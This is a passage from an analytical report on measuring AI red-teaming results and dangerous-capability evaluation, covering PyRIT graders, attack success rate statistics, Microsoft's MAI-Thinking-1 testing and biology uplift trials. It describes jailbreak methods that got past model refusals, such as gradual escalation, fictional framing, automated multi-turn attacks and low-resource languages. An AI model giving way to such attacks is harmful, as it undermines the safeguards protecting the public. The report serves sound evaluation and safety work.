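The reported success rate would be 26%, and more than nine in ten of the apparent successes would be mistakes. Another published configuration of the same grader has a false-positive rate of about 12%, which would lower the reported rate to 13%. The grader may make fewer mistakes in real runs, since the human-graded set may contain more borderline replies than a typical test, and short, plain refusals are easy to recognise. Still, someone should read the apparent successes before anyone quotes the rate.

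A more basic problem for capability evaluators is that this grader counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even a confident but nonsensical answer to a question about pathogens. A helpful-only model, the version evaluators most want to test, would score close to 100% regardless of its capabilities.

PyRIT also has graders that rate how severe a reply is. One scored 0.85 for agreement with people on violent content, where 1 is perfect, but the same kind of grader scored only 0.49 on exploits, which Microsoft classes as weak. RAND found that AI graders made average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points on open-ended answers. Its best single grader did at least as well as the non-experts in a small pilot and cost far less. AI graders are useful for sorting thousands of answers, but a threshold decision about weapons would need a comparison with experts.

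### What an attack success rate means

Even with a perfect grader, two attack success rates may measure different things. The name suggests the share of attacks that worked, but researchers usually report the share of goals that they reached, and they may have tried many times for each goal. Suppose a single attempt succeeds 2% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is:

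1 − (1 − 0.02)^100 = 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

Two teams could report attack success rates of 2% and 87% for the same model and attack. The rates are comparable only if both teams used the same goals, grader and number of attempts.

Some published comparisons are nearly this lopsided. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a study in which a new jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% and an established one 31%. The new method had 392 attempts at each goal, from which a scoring model picked the most promising reply, while the established method had only one attempt. A method that works 1% of the time would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

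The researchers, all at Microsoft, then tested how well repetition alone works. They sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another study to one of Meta's Llama 2 models without any jailbreak. They sent each prompt 50 times, with the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, set high. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the study that supplied the prompts had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different grader. A red team should therefore check that an attack beats repeating the plain prompt before crediting the attack's ingenuity.

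The average for a single attempt can also hide how risk is spread across goals. Two models tested on the same 100 goals could both have a single-attempt rate of 2%. If the first has a 2% chance of complying with each goal on each attempt, it will have complied with about 87 goals after 100 attempts at each. If the second always complies with two of the goals and never with the other 98, it will have complied with only two. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder form of this in Llama 2. Raising the temperature over most of its range left the single-attempt rate near 20%, while the share of goals reached at least once in 49 attempts went up.

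A demonstration in Microsoft's *Adaptive Scenarios*, part of PyRIT's documentation, shows that one small test can produce several different success rates. In this mode, PyRIT favours the techniques that have worked best so far and moves on to the next goal after a success. Plain prompts achieved one of the seven goals (14%). PyRIT then made 14 attempts with attack techniques, and six succeeded (43%), achieving six of the seven goals (86%). PyRIT displayed an overall rate of 46% because it pooled its records of plain prompts, goals and individual attempts, counting 13 successes in 28. Another run against the same model, with 21 goals and different settings, gave an overall rate of 18%, so someone who saw only the two overall rates might think they came from different models.

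The relevant rate depends on the attacker. A person trying to break into a computer can see whether an attempt worked and, if it didn't, ask the model for another, so the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts matters. A novice with 100 sets of laboratory instructions may have no way to tell which set is correct. In that case, the 87% would overstate the danger, perhaps by a lot.

Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to settle such questions in advance with a "probabilistic threat model". This specifies what counts as success, the range of goals that the test prompts are meant to represent, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources. Such a threat model would also suit capability evaluation, and it would add an entry for resources, which the AI Red Team's own scheme lacks.

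The goals also need checking, because some of the 160 supposedly harmful prompts asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. A model that answered the others might look dangerous when it was only being useful.

A grader can distort a comparison between two models even when it is equally accurate on both. In an example from the same paper, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the grader judges about 80% of each model's replies correctly. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the expected measured rate of harmful answers is 46% for one model and 60% for the other. Similarly, graders often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe answer for harmful compliance. A developer comparing this year's model with last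 year's could be misled in the same way if the new model words its refusals differently. The researchers recommend reporting a grader's performance separately for each model and each attack method.

This matters when someone uses the rate to rank models or to argue that one is safe, but it matters little to testers who use PyRIT only to find failures.

### From harmful replies to completed tasks

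Grading replies is also a poor way to test agents, AI systems that take actions with software tools. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that answers politely while leaking data through a tool. PyRIT can score tool use as well as text, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced a public preview of its commercial version for testing agents. But the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) found that the open-source tool has no built-in way to run agents or call their tools, so someone else must supply a working agent.

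*GreyZone* (2026) tested PyRIT and three rival tools on 46 scenarios involving agents, three times each, and counted a success only after verifying the outcome. PyRIT, Dreadnode and Promptfoo each succeeded in 35 of 138 runs, or about 25%. DeepTeam succeeded in 29, a gap small enough to be chance. Some scenarios gave partial credit, and on total points PyRIT beat Dreadnode in two of the three rounds and lost in the other, so a single round could have put either one ahead. Verifying outcomes removes much of the doubt about the grader, but it doesn't show whether the other 75% of runs failed because the agents were secure or because the attacks were weak.

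Capability evaluators also need to verify outcomes, but they check whether the model completed a task. The UK government's AI Security Institute released *Inspect*, an open-source framework for this, in 2024. An evaluation starts from a dataset in which each task comes with a correct answer or guidance for grading. A solver runs the model on the task, and a scorer checks the result against that answer or guidance. One of the introductory examples asks where a character will look for a sweater that she has moved to the pantry. The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, collects its answer and has it criticise its own work. These steps are a form of elicitation, which the evaluator can extend with tools, a longer exchange or a complete agent.

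| | PyRIT | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Typical goal | Something the target should refuse or prevent | A task with a correct answer or checkable result |
| Software around the model | Tries to get past its safeguards | Helps it do the task |
| Setting | A model or product that is already running | A bare model, or a sandbox set up for the task |
| Meaning of success | A safeguard failed | The model completed the task |
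| Role for a person | Attacks the system by hand | Attempts the model's task, as a baseline |

Some tasks need a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, because the model has to write and run code that nobody has checked. The UK AI Security Institute classifies isolation by the tools the model can use, how well the sandbox protects the computer it runs on, and how much access the model has to outside networks. Inspect can also run existing coding agents such as Claude Code, so evaluators don't have to build every agent.

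An evaluation run in Inspect can still be invalid. Like PyRIT, Inspect offers language models as graders, and they make the same kinds of error. In both tools, a score from the best of 100 attempts isn't comparable with a score from a single attempt. The UK AI Security Institute supplies more than 200 ready-made evaluations, but an evaluator still has to show that the chosen tasks represent the steps of a realistic attack.

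### Adapting PyRIT for capability evaluation

A team that already runs PyRIT could reuse much of it for dangerous-capability evaluation. The code that sends thousands of requests, waits when a service is overloaded and resumes interrupted runs works for any subject. Microsoft has used PyRIT for a million test conversations with a cybersecurity model. The stored conversations would be just as useful to a capability evaluator, who needs to see whether a model failed because it lacked the skill or because a tool broke.

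Evaluators could also keep the code for multi-turn conversations, but use the second model to help the target instead of tricking it. The second model would pass on error messages or ask the target to check its work. Converters would mostly be a hindrance, because a helpful-only model doesn't need a disguised request, and an odd encoding could make the task harder to understand and lower the score. Evaluators should also turn off the rule that ends a test at the first success, because they need to know how reliably the model can do the task.

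They would have to replace the objective, the scorer and the task environment. The password test shows why the environment matters. The chat assistant already had the password, so extracting it showed only that the assistant couldn't keep a secret. If evaluators instead hide a password on a practice server and give the model tools to attack it, the scorer can be the same string search, but the model has to break into the server to get the password. The evaluators must build the server, make sure there is a way in, and check that the model can't guess the password or find it somewhere easier.

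Biology tasks can rarely be graded by searching the model's output for a string, so subject-matter experts have to write the task and check the grader. Experience with PyRIT or Inspect helps little with that work.

A human baseline also takes more work. Inspect lets a person attempt the same computing task in the same environment as the model, so evaluators can compare their scores. This comparison still doesn't measure uplift, because the person and the model work separately.

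## MAI-Thinking-1: extensive red-teaming without capability evaluation

Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1, its first in-house reasoning model, in June 2026. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models, trained the model from scratch instead of teaching it to imitate another developer's model. The technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, describes thousands of adversarial tests and states in one sentence that dangerous-capability evaluation was outside the scope of the release. Microsoft already had a policy for such evaluations, so the case shows how a company with an experienced product red team decides when it needs them.

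### Red-teaming during development

Microsoft AI ran fifteen internal red-team engagements while building the model. Testers, screened for skill at adversarial prompting, worked through more than 2,170 scenarios in 25 policy categories. Each scenario gave the tester a goal, some background, a category of rule to break, and five to ten turns of conversation to succeed. The testing was mainly in English and did not cover the model's use of software tools, although the company had trained it to work as an agent.

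Different testers working on different versions kept finding the same few kinds of attack, such as gradual escalation and fictional framing. Microsoft AI concluded that it should fix these patterns instead of individual prompts, and used the patterns to collect new training examples. Attack success fell by roughly 22% between the early versions and the final candidate across the categories that most needed fixing. It fell by about 44% for jailbreaks, 43% for hate and fairness, 30% for child safety and 20% for mental health.

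These falls are hard to interpret because the developers don't give the starting rates. If attacks had originally succeeded in 30% of scenarios, a 22% fall would leave a success rate of about 23%. The overall figure is also close to the smallest of the four, so many of the attacks that originally succeeded must have been in mental health or in categories that the report doesn't list. Spread evenly, the 2,170 scenarios come to only about 87 per category. Even if all 87 attacks in a category failed, the rule of three means that result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 3.4%.

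Microsoft's AI Red Team, which is separate from the model's developers, also tested the model, as did outside vendors. They concentrated on areas where fixed tests are weakest: automated attacks, harmful code, mental health and languages other than English. They found that the model was vulnerable to software that tries many lines of conversation to find one that works, and that it answered some requests in less widely spoken languages even though it reliably refused them in English. The developers trained the model on new examples of both problems. Microsoft AI reports a large improvement against the automated attacks and a smaller gap between languages, though the languages with the least training data still need more work.

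For a broader comparison, the developers took 2,500 harmful scenarios and turned them into about 9,500 jailbreak prompts. They ran these against their own model and three competitors, with the following attack success rates:

| Kind of attack | MAI-Thinking-1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simple change to the request | 4.4% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Several changes combined | 17.6% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 15.0% |
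| Repeated or adaptive attempts | 26.8% | 32.3% | 25.1% | 26.4% |

MAI-Thinking-1 did about as well as the others, a respectable result for a first model, especially since the competitors' figures benefit from their providers' safety filters. But the developers had used several of the same attack methods, including PyRIT's templates, to produce training data, so the model may do worse against methods it wasn't trained on.

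The product red team's skills and methods carried over to this model with little trouble. Skilled adversarial prompters found real weaknesses, PyRIT supplied attacks for training and testing, and the developers acted on the results. All of this work was about whether the model would break Microsoft's rules.

### The missing evaluation

In Section 5.2 of the technical report, which describes the independent red-teaming, Microsoft AI writes that "structured dangerous-capability / uplift evaluations" are "out of scope for this release". The sentence cites earlier research on such evaluations, so the developers knew what they were leaving out, but they don't say why.

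The report does include a good result on weapons. In an internal test covering eight kinds of harm, AI judges scored each model on whether it handled sensitive requests safely and whether it answered harmless ones. MAI-Thinking-1 balanced the two better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in five of the eight, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons were among its largest gains. A reader could easily mistake this for evidence that the model falls below a dangerous-capability threshold.

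The judges graded behaviour rather than capability, so the results don't show whether a model has dangerous capabilities. A model that knew almost nothing about pathogens but tried to answer every question would fail the test, despite being nearly harmless. An expert model that refused 98% of the time would pass, even though it would be dangerous if someone got past its refusals.

More than a quarter of the adaptive jailbreak prompts got past MAI-Thinking-1's refusals. Microsoft AI doesn't break that figure down by subject, so the success rate for weapons prompts may be much lower. But when an attack succeeds, the harm depends on how useful the answer is, and nobody reported measuring that.

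A capability evaluation would show how much the model's science training and safety filtering affected its dangerous capabilities. Microsoft trained the model on more than five million problems in science, mathematics and related subjects, of which about 11% were chemistry and 2% biology. These were textbook-style questions, and skill at them may not help anyone in a laboratory. Microsoft also filtered the training data for safety, which could have removed some dangerous knowledge.

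The developers probably had a convenient starting point for a dangerous-capability evaluation. They built MAI-Thinking-1 by training three specialist models and combining them. One specialised in science, mathematics and competitive programming, another in working as an agent, and the third in being helpful and safe. Only the third had safety training, so the science specialist was presumably close to a helpful-only model.

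Microsoft AI did have release thresholds. Every candidate had to reach a minimum score on a fixed set of safety tests without doing worse than the previous version. To set the minimum, the developers plotted how safety traded off against needless refusals and general quality in recent versions, and looked for the point where small gains in safety began to reduce quality sharply. The minimum therefore depends on what the developers can currently achieve, whereas a capability threshold has to stay fixed, because the amount of help someone needs to make a weapon doesn't depend on how well current models balance safety and helpfulness. If the next model knew far more about weapons and refused just as often, it could pass Microsoft AI's tests with the same score.

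### What the Frontier Governance Framework requires

Microsoft's policy on dangerous capabilities grew out of voluntary commitments that it and fifteen other AI companies made in May 2024. The first version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025), tracked three capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyberoperations; and advanced autonomy. In February 2026 the company added loss of control, meaning a model's ability to undermine human efforts to direct it or shut it down, and harmful manipulation of people at scale.

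The current version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, has two stages. The first screens models using benchmarks for general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. Microsoft calls these leading indicators because it expects a model with dangerous abilities to show unusual general abilities first. It runs the benchmarks during and after pre-training (the long first phase of training, on a huge body of text), after later training and before deployment, then at least every six months.

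A model that shows frontier capabilities in the screening goes on to a deeper assessment, which is a full dangerous-capability evaluation. Evaluators must make a serious effort to elicit the model's capabilities, which can include having several copies of it work together, and they match this effort to the resources of the attackers they have in mind. They also record their assumptions and any doubts about the test, and consider the model's uplift over existing tools, including models that anyone can download.

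The assessment ends with a risk level for each capability. Microsoft has defined the levels for three of the five capabilities and is still defining them for loss of control and manipulation.

| Level | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Doesn't answer, or gives only public information | Gathers public information but can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Does a few basic tasks that take a person under an hour |
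| Medium | Gives a PhD-level expert some help with a known threat | Partly automates simple phishing or spoofing for a low-skilled attacker | Does a few hours' work but needs people when something complex goes wrong |
| High | Gives meaningful uplift to an expert on a novel threat, or to someone with a science education on a known one | Gives a low-to-medium-skilled attacker meaningful uplift in highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Does several days' general work, or nearly all coding at expert level |
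| Critical | Gives an expert meaningful uplift on a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a known one much easier for a low-skilled person | Gives a low-skilled attacker meaningful uplift in exploiting major vulnerabilities, or lets well-resourced experts defeat hardened targets in new ways | Fully automates AI research at a fraction of the human cost |

Microsoft can deploy a model rated low or medium under its ordinary rules. A high or critical rating requires further review and enough safeguards to bring the risk down to medium or below. The company has promised to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce the risk that far.

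The levels leave a lot to evaluators' judgement. Microsoft does not quantify "meaningful uplift", so two careful teams could rate the same trial differently. The lowest level for weapons also includes any model that "does not respond" to the relevant questions, which, read literally, would count a well-trained refusal as evidence of low capability. The elicitation rules imply the opposite, and evaluators would have to follow them strictly to avoid mistaking refusal for inability.

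### Two ways to start a threat model

The framework also requires risk modelling, which the first version mentioned only in passing. For each tracked capability, Microsoft and outside experts choose specific scenarios and attackers, then work out how an AI model might make the attack easier or harder. They estimate how likely and severe the result would be, and identify the technical bottlenecks, the steps where attackers usually get stuck. If a model clearly can't help with an essential bottleneck, evaluators can rule out that scenario early. The remaining scenarios determine what they test in depth.

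A product red team usually starts instead with a system that people are about to use. MAI-Thinking-1's internal testers started with a list of the company's rules and a goal for breaking each one, which is even closer to the product.

Product red-teaming and capability evaluation can lead to opposite conclusions about the same answer. Suppose that, according to a risk model, a small group with some scientific training could easily get published instructions for a weapon but would probably fail when the first batch didn't work. If an AI model recites the instructions, a product tester would record a serious failure, because Microsoft doesn't want its product to do that. A capability evaluator might rate the model's dangerous capability as low, because the instructions were already public. The evaluator would be much more worried if the model could work out from a vague description why the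 batch had failed, even if every sentence sounded like ordinary laboratory advice.

Product testers could learn to use such a risk model, but someone else would have to tell them where the bottlenecks are.

### Whether the framework applied

Microsoft applies the framework to only some of its models. The first version required screening for models that took more than 10^26 operations to pre-train, and for models that Microsoft was optimising for frontier capabilities or expected to have them. Under the current version, Microsoft screens any model that falls under frontier-model rules such as the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act or New York's RAISE Act, as well as models it has substantially retrained.

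The EU and Californian laws both use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training, as a rough measure of how powerful a model is. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, though regulators can also designate models below that threshold. California's threshold is 10^26.

The usual estimate of training compute multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and another four when training adjusts the model. MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion of them for any one token, so only those count. Pre-training used 30 trillion tokens:

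6 × (35 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

The technical report gives the exact number of active parameters, 34.7 billion, and describes a second phase of training that added 3.55 trillion tokens. These figures slightly refine the estimate of total training compute, to about 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

The hardware figures provide a check on the pre-training part. The developers used 8,192 chips, each capable of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, and ran them at about 20% of that speed. They lost 51 hours to failures and slowdowns, or 10% of the run, which leaves about 459 hours of productive work:

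8,192 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.20 × 459 × 3,600 ≈ 6.8 × 10^24

That is within 10% of the first estimate, so the inputs look sound. The model's training compute is about 70% of the EU threshold and 7% of the Californian one.

However, these calculations leave out reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. Microsoft AI gives no total for it, but the biggest job used 4,864 chips, most of them generating attempts. The model would have passed the EU threshold if reinforcement learning added about 3 × 10^24 operations. If those chips were as fast as the ones used in pre-training and ran at 10% of full speed (a guess), that would take about four weeks. Microsoft dates the first use of the training data to March 2026, three months before release, so four weeks is quite possible. The AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation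 of synthetic training data in the total, so much of this work would probably count. At the same rate, the model would need more than two years to reach the Californian threshold.

MAI-Thinking-1 therefore appears to have been well outside California's law and may have been just outside the EU's. If neither law covered it, and New York's didn't either, Microsoft's own framework did not require even the screening test. Microsoft could settle the question by publishing the total.

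### The public preview in August

Microsoft AI released MAI-Thinking-1 in June, at first only to selected customers. Its *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, published with that release, refers readers to the technical report for safety results. On 12 August 2026 Microsoft opened the model to the public as a preview, which gave the company a second chance to publish a capability assessment.

The documents that accompanied the preview don't include a dangerous-capability evaluation. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) discusses the balance between safety and needless refusals. The product page, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), lists uses for which Microsoft hasn't evaluated the model, including fully autonomous work on untrusted material without human oversight. This omission matches the gap in the internal red-teaming, which left out tools.

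The model had probably changed since June as well. According to Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), some of the training data dates from as late as July. The product page describes shorter reasoning, broader training in tool use and work to reduce needless refusals. These changes can affect both what a model can do and what it will agree to do, so the June red-team results may not describe the August version exactly. Any extra training also added to a compute total already near the EU threshold.

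### A proportionate omission or a gap in practice

The case for leaving out the evaluation is that MAI-Thinking-1 was behind the frontier. DeepSeek V4, which anyone can download, beat it on all six of the mathematics, science and coding tests for which Microsoft AI lists both scores, including 90% to 84% on graduate-level science questions. Someone looking for help with a weapon could use DeepSeek V4 instead and train it to stop refusing. The framework compares a model with what is already available, and by that standard MAI-Thinking-1 probably added little risk.

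Experts who can design and grade a weapons evaluation are also scarce, so it makes sense to spend their time on the strongest models. Microsoft applies this reasoning to public policy too. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for compulsory government testing before release, but only for models that define the frontier.

The argument is weaker than it first appears because it relies on general benchmarks to predict specific dangers. Microsoft accepts a benchmark as a leading indicator only if the best models typically score below 70%, since an easier test can't show which model is ahead. Of the eight public tests of mathematics, science and coding in the technical report, only SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs, meets that condition. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 52.8% on it, against 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 58.6% for the best model listed. Microsoft advertises this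 on its product page as matching frontier performance. The first version of the framework defined frontier capabilities as going beyond the existing frontier, but the current version omits this definition, so it's unclear whether a model that only matches the frontier should go on to the deeper assessment.

A model with ordinary general capabilities can also be exceptionally good at one dangerous task. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), published in November, describes a cheap specialised model that beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a cybersecurity benchmark. Total compute would be a poor guide to the risks of such a model.

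Omitting capability evaluation seems defensible for this model, since MAI-Thinking-1 seems unlikely to have given anyone a decisive advantage over existing models. It is harder to defend as a general practice, because the developers describe the model as the first product of a process for building steadily stronger ones. A weak model is a good one to practise on. Evaluators can learn whether their tasks work, how much elicitation changes the score and what a harmless result looks like before a release depends on the answer. Without those results, Microsoft will have no earlier score for comparison when one of its reasoning models reaches the frontier.

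A full uplift trial would have been excessive for that purpose. Microsoft could have run the leading-indicator benchmarks, tested the science specialist on a small set of weapons and cyber tasks, and published the scores with a paragraph explaining why it stopped there. It may have done some of this privately, but outsiders have to infer from chip counts whether the company's policy applied to the model.

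## Biological evaluations: measuring what people can do with a model's help

The evaluation missing from the MAI-Thinking-1 release would normally have included biology tests, which frontier AI developers run in several forms. Question sets cost little to use once experts have written them. Planning tasks need specialists to design and grade them. The most expensive tests are controlled trials, in which some volunteers work with a model and others work without it. These trials take a day or two on paper, or weeks in a real laboratory.

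The tests that are easy to run are mainly useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities in weak models. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' abilities and safeguards, describes most of the tests as rule-out evaluations, meant to show that a model falls below a threshold. A model that can't answer questions about laboratory work probably can't guide someone through it. A high score proves much less, because guiding someone involves more than answering questions. Showing that a model has crossed a threshold takes a rule-in evaluation, which is harder to run and typically needs human volunteers.

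### Question sets that models now pass

The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting, 172 of which include images. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts developed and reviewed the questions, and the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Anthropic uses the strictest scoring rule, which gives a model credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one.

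Experts averaged 22.1% under this rule. Experts can average this little even if they judge most statements correctly. For example, if a question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time, with independent errors, the expert will get all five right on only 22% of questions (0.74^5 ≈ 0.22).

Anthropic set its threshold at the experts' average, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already passed it before Opus 4 came out, so Anthropic could no longer use the test to clear a new model. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting a score of 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1. It had also just updated the test software, and the update reversed the order of two earlier models, which suggests that gaps of a few points on this test don't mean much. Opus 5 had led Mythos 5 by 59% to 56% on the old version, but trailed it by 55% to 59% on the new one.

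Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* charts several other biology question sets and finds the same pattern, with models mostly scoring below experts in early 2023 and soon approaching perfect scores.

Private questions about weapons are harder, but they depend on human graders. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte wrote 33 for Anthropic, and three groups, ranging from science graduates to specialists with doctorates, answered them to provide baselines. Opus 4 beat the specialists on 17 questions, well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. Sonnet 3.7, an older and generally weaker model, had beaten them on 18. Anthropic puts little trust in the result because the human grading varied so much.

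### Planning tasks and specialist judges

In a long-form task, the model must produce a complete piece of work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed two such tasks with Anthropic, Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science. In both, the model works alone with software tools to design a workflow and write laboratory protocols for it. For Opus 4, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the threshold and one above 80% as ruling it in, with further tests for anything in between. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other.

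Those scores are based on the model's best work in five attempts. On another set of questions, about engineering harmless organisms, Anthropic averaged the attempts instead. Opus 4 scored 45%, and would have scored 81% if Anthropic had counted the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. A novice might not be able to pick out the best of five laboratory plans either, but counting the best attempt is the cautious choice when the aim is to rule out a danger.

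Specialists can also assess a model by talking to it, which Anthropic calls expert red-teaming. Deloitte staff with long experience in biosecurity questioned Opus 4 for three days, using both the ordinary version and a helpful-only one. They noted substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. A product tester would recognise the format, but would have needed to know enough biology to see the errors.

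### The missing comparison group

Expert red-teaming also tends to lack a comparison with ordinary tools, which Vaccaro and colleagues find missing from most red-team reports. Suppose testers get correct answers from a model to 30 of 40 sensitive questions. Their transcripts don't show how many questions similar people could have answered with a search engine. If that number is also 30, the model has added nothing, but if it is six, the model has increased the number of correct answers fivefold.

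Having experts grade the answers doesn't solve the problem. Google once asked specialists to judge whether its Gemini models answered 50 adversarial questions accurately. Vaccaro and colleagues object that the specialists only graded the answers, so the exercise couldn't show what someone might do with them.

Written formally, their uplift ratio is:

U = HAI / H

Here HAI is the performance of people who have the AI, and H is that of similar people with only ordinary tools. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition, in which the AI works alone, because a volunteer may simply be passing on the model's answer. This gives a second ratio, for synergy:

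S = HAI / max(H, AI)

If S is below 1, the combination does worse than the people or the model would do alone. This happened in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), which gave novices up to 13 hours for written biology problems from eight sets. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

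The uplift ratio behaves badly when H is close to zero. A small trial can produce an infinite ratio, the researchers' flag for the highest scrutiny, by chance. Suppose the model is useless, and 10% of people succeed with or without it. In a trial with ten people in each group, the probability that nobody succeeds in the control group and at least one person succeeds in the other is:

0.9^10 × (1 − 0.9^10) ≈ 0.23

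Nearly a quarter of such trials would raise the flag over a useless model.

The result also depends on which ordinary tools the control group has. For Opus 4, Anthropic measured success against what people could do with the tools of 2023. Microsoft's framework compares a model with whatever is already available, including other models. If each generation of models made people 1.3 times as successful as the last, no generation would look alarming compared with its predecessor, but after five generations people would be 3.7 times as successful. Evaluators can detect that cumulative increase with a fixed baseline, but a moving baseline is better for deciding whether withholding a particular model would reduce risk.

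### Anthropic's trial on paper

Anthropic ran a controlled planning trial for Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten outside participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. The uplift was 1.70x for Sonnet 4 and 2.53x for Opus 4. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

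Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and released it with stronger safeguards. That was sensible because the trial was small. Anthropic reports the two averages as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13%. If those are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.8 to 3.6, so the true uplift could have been above 2.8.

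The upper threshold of 5 was less well chosen, because no model could have reached it on this test. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have given an uplift of only 4.

The rubric also affected the measured uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues list an uplift of 2.1 for Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic's earlier report, but under Deloitte's updated rubric the figure was 1.53. If both figures come from the same plans, as seems likely, regrading alone removed more than half of the apparent gain over the control group.

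In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, with running a trial of this kind. Two older trials had found no statistically significant uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues list an uplift of 0.94 for 15 teams planning attacks, and 1.15 in an OpenAI study of 100 people doing related research tasks.

### A trial in a real laboratory

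In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether help from a model carries over to physical work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to a group with internet access only and 77 to a group that also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers had switched off the safety classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges.

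The participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together imitated the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The main measure was the share of participants who completed the three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

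| | Anthropic's planning trial | Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Groups of 8–10 | 153 novices in two groups |
| Time | Up to two days | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Measure | Average score for a written plan | Share of people who completed three core tasks |
| Internet only | 25% | 6.6% |
| With a model | 63% (Claude Opus 4) | 5.2% (choice of models from three developers) |
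| Uplift ratio | 2.53 | 0.79 |

Other results from the laboratory were more favourable to the models. In the cell-culture task, which involves keeping cells alive and growing, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the group with models finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

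After seeing how few people finished, the researchers pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The best guess is a modest benefit, but the data are also compatible with none. The interval makes a fivefold effect on a typical task very unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models.

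### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, which called for roughly 75 people in each group. But just 6.6% of the control group succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The calculation is the same one that gave 290 pictures per version in the gender-bias example. Suppose 10% of people succeed with ordinary tools, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20% at the usual 5% significance level. The number needed in each group is:

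n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

So the trial needs about 200 people in each group. On Hong and colleagues' timetable, those 400 people would spend more than 62,000 hours in the laboratory in total.

Even that leaves a one-in-five chance of missing a real doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm, so they want at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. In this example, that means replacing 0.84 with 1.645, which raises the requirement to about 325 people per group. Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers who find no significant difference to test whether the effect lies within limits set in advance. A study can find no significant difference without ruling out a doubling, and Hong and colleagues' data don't rule one out.

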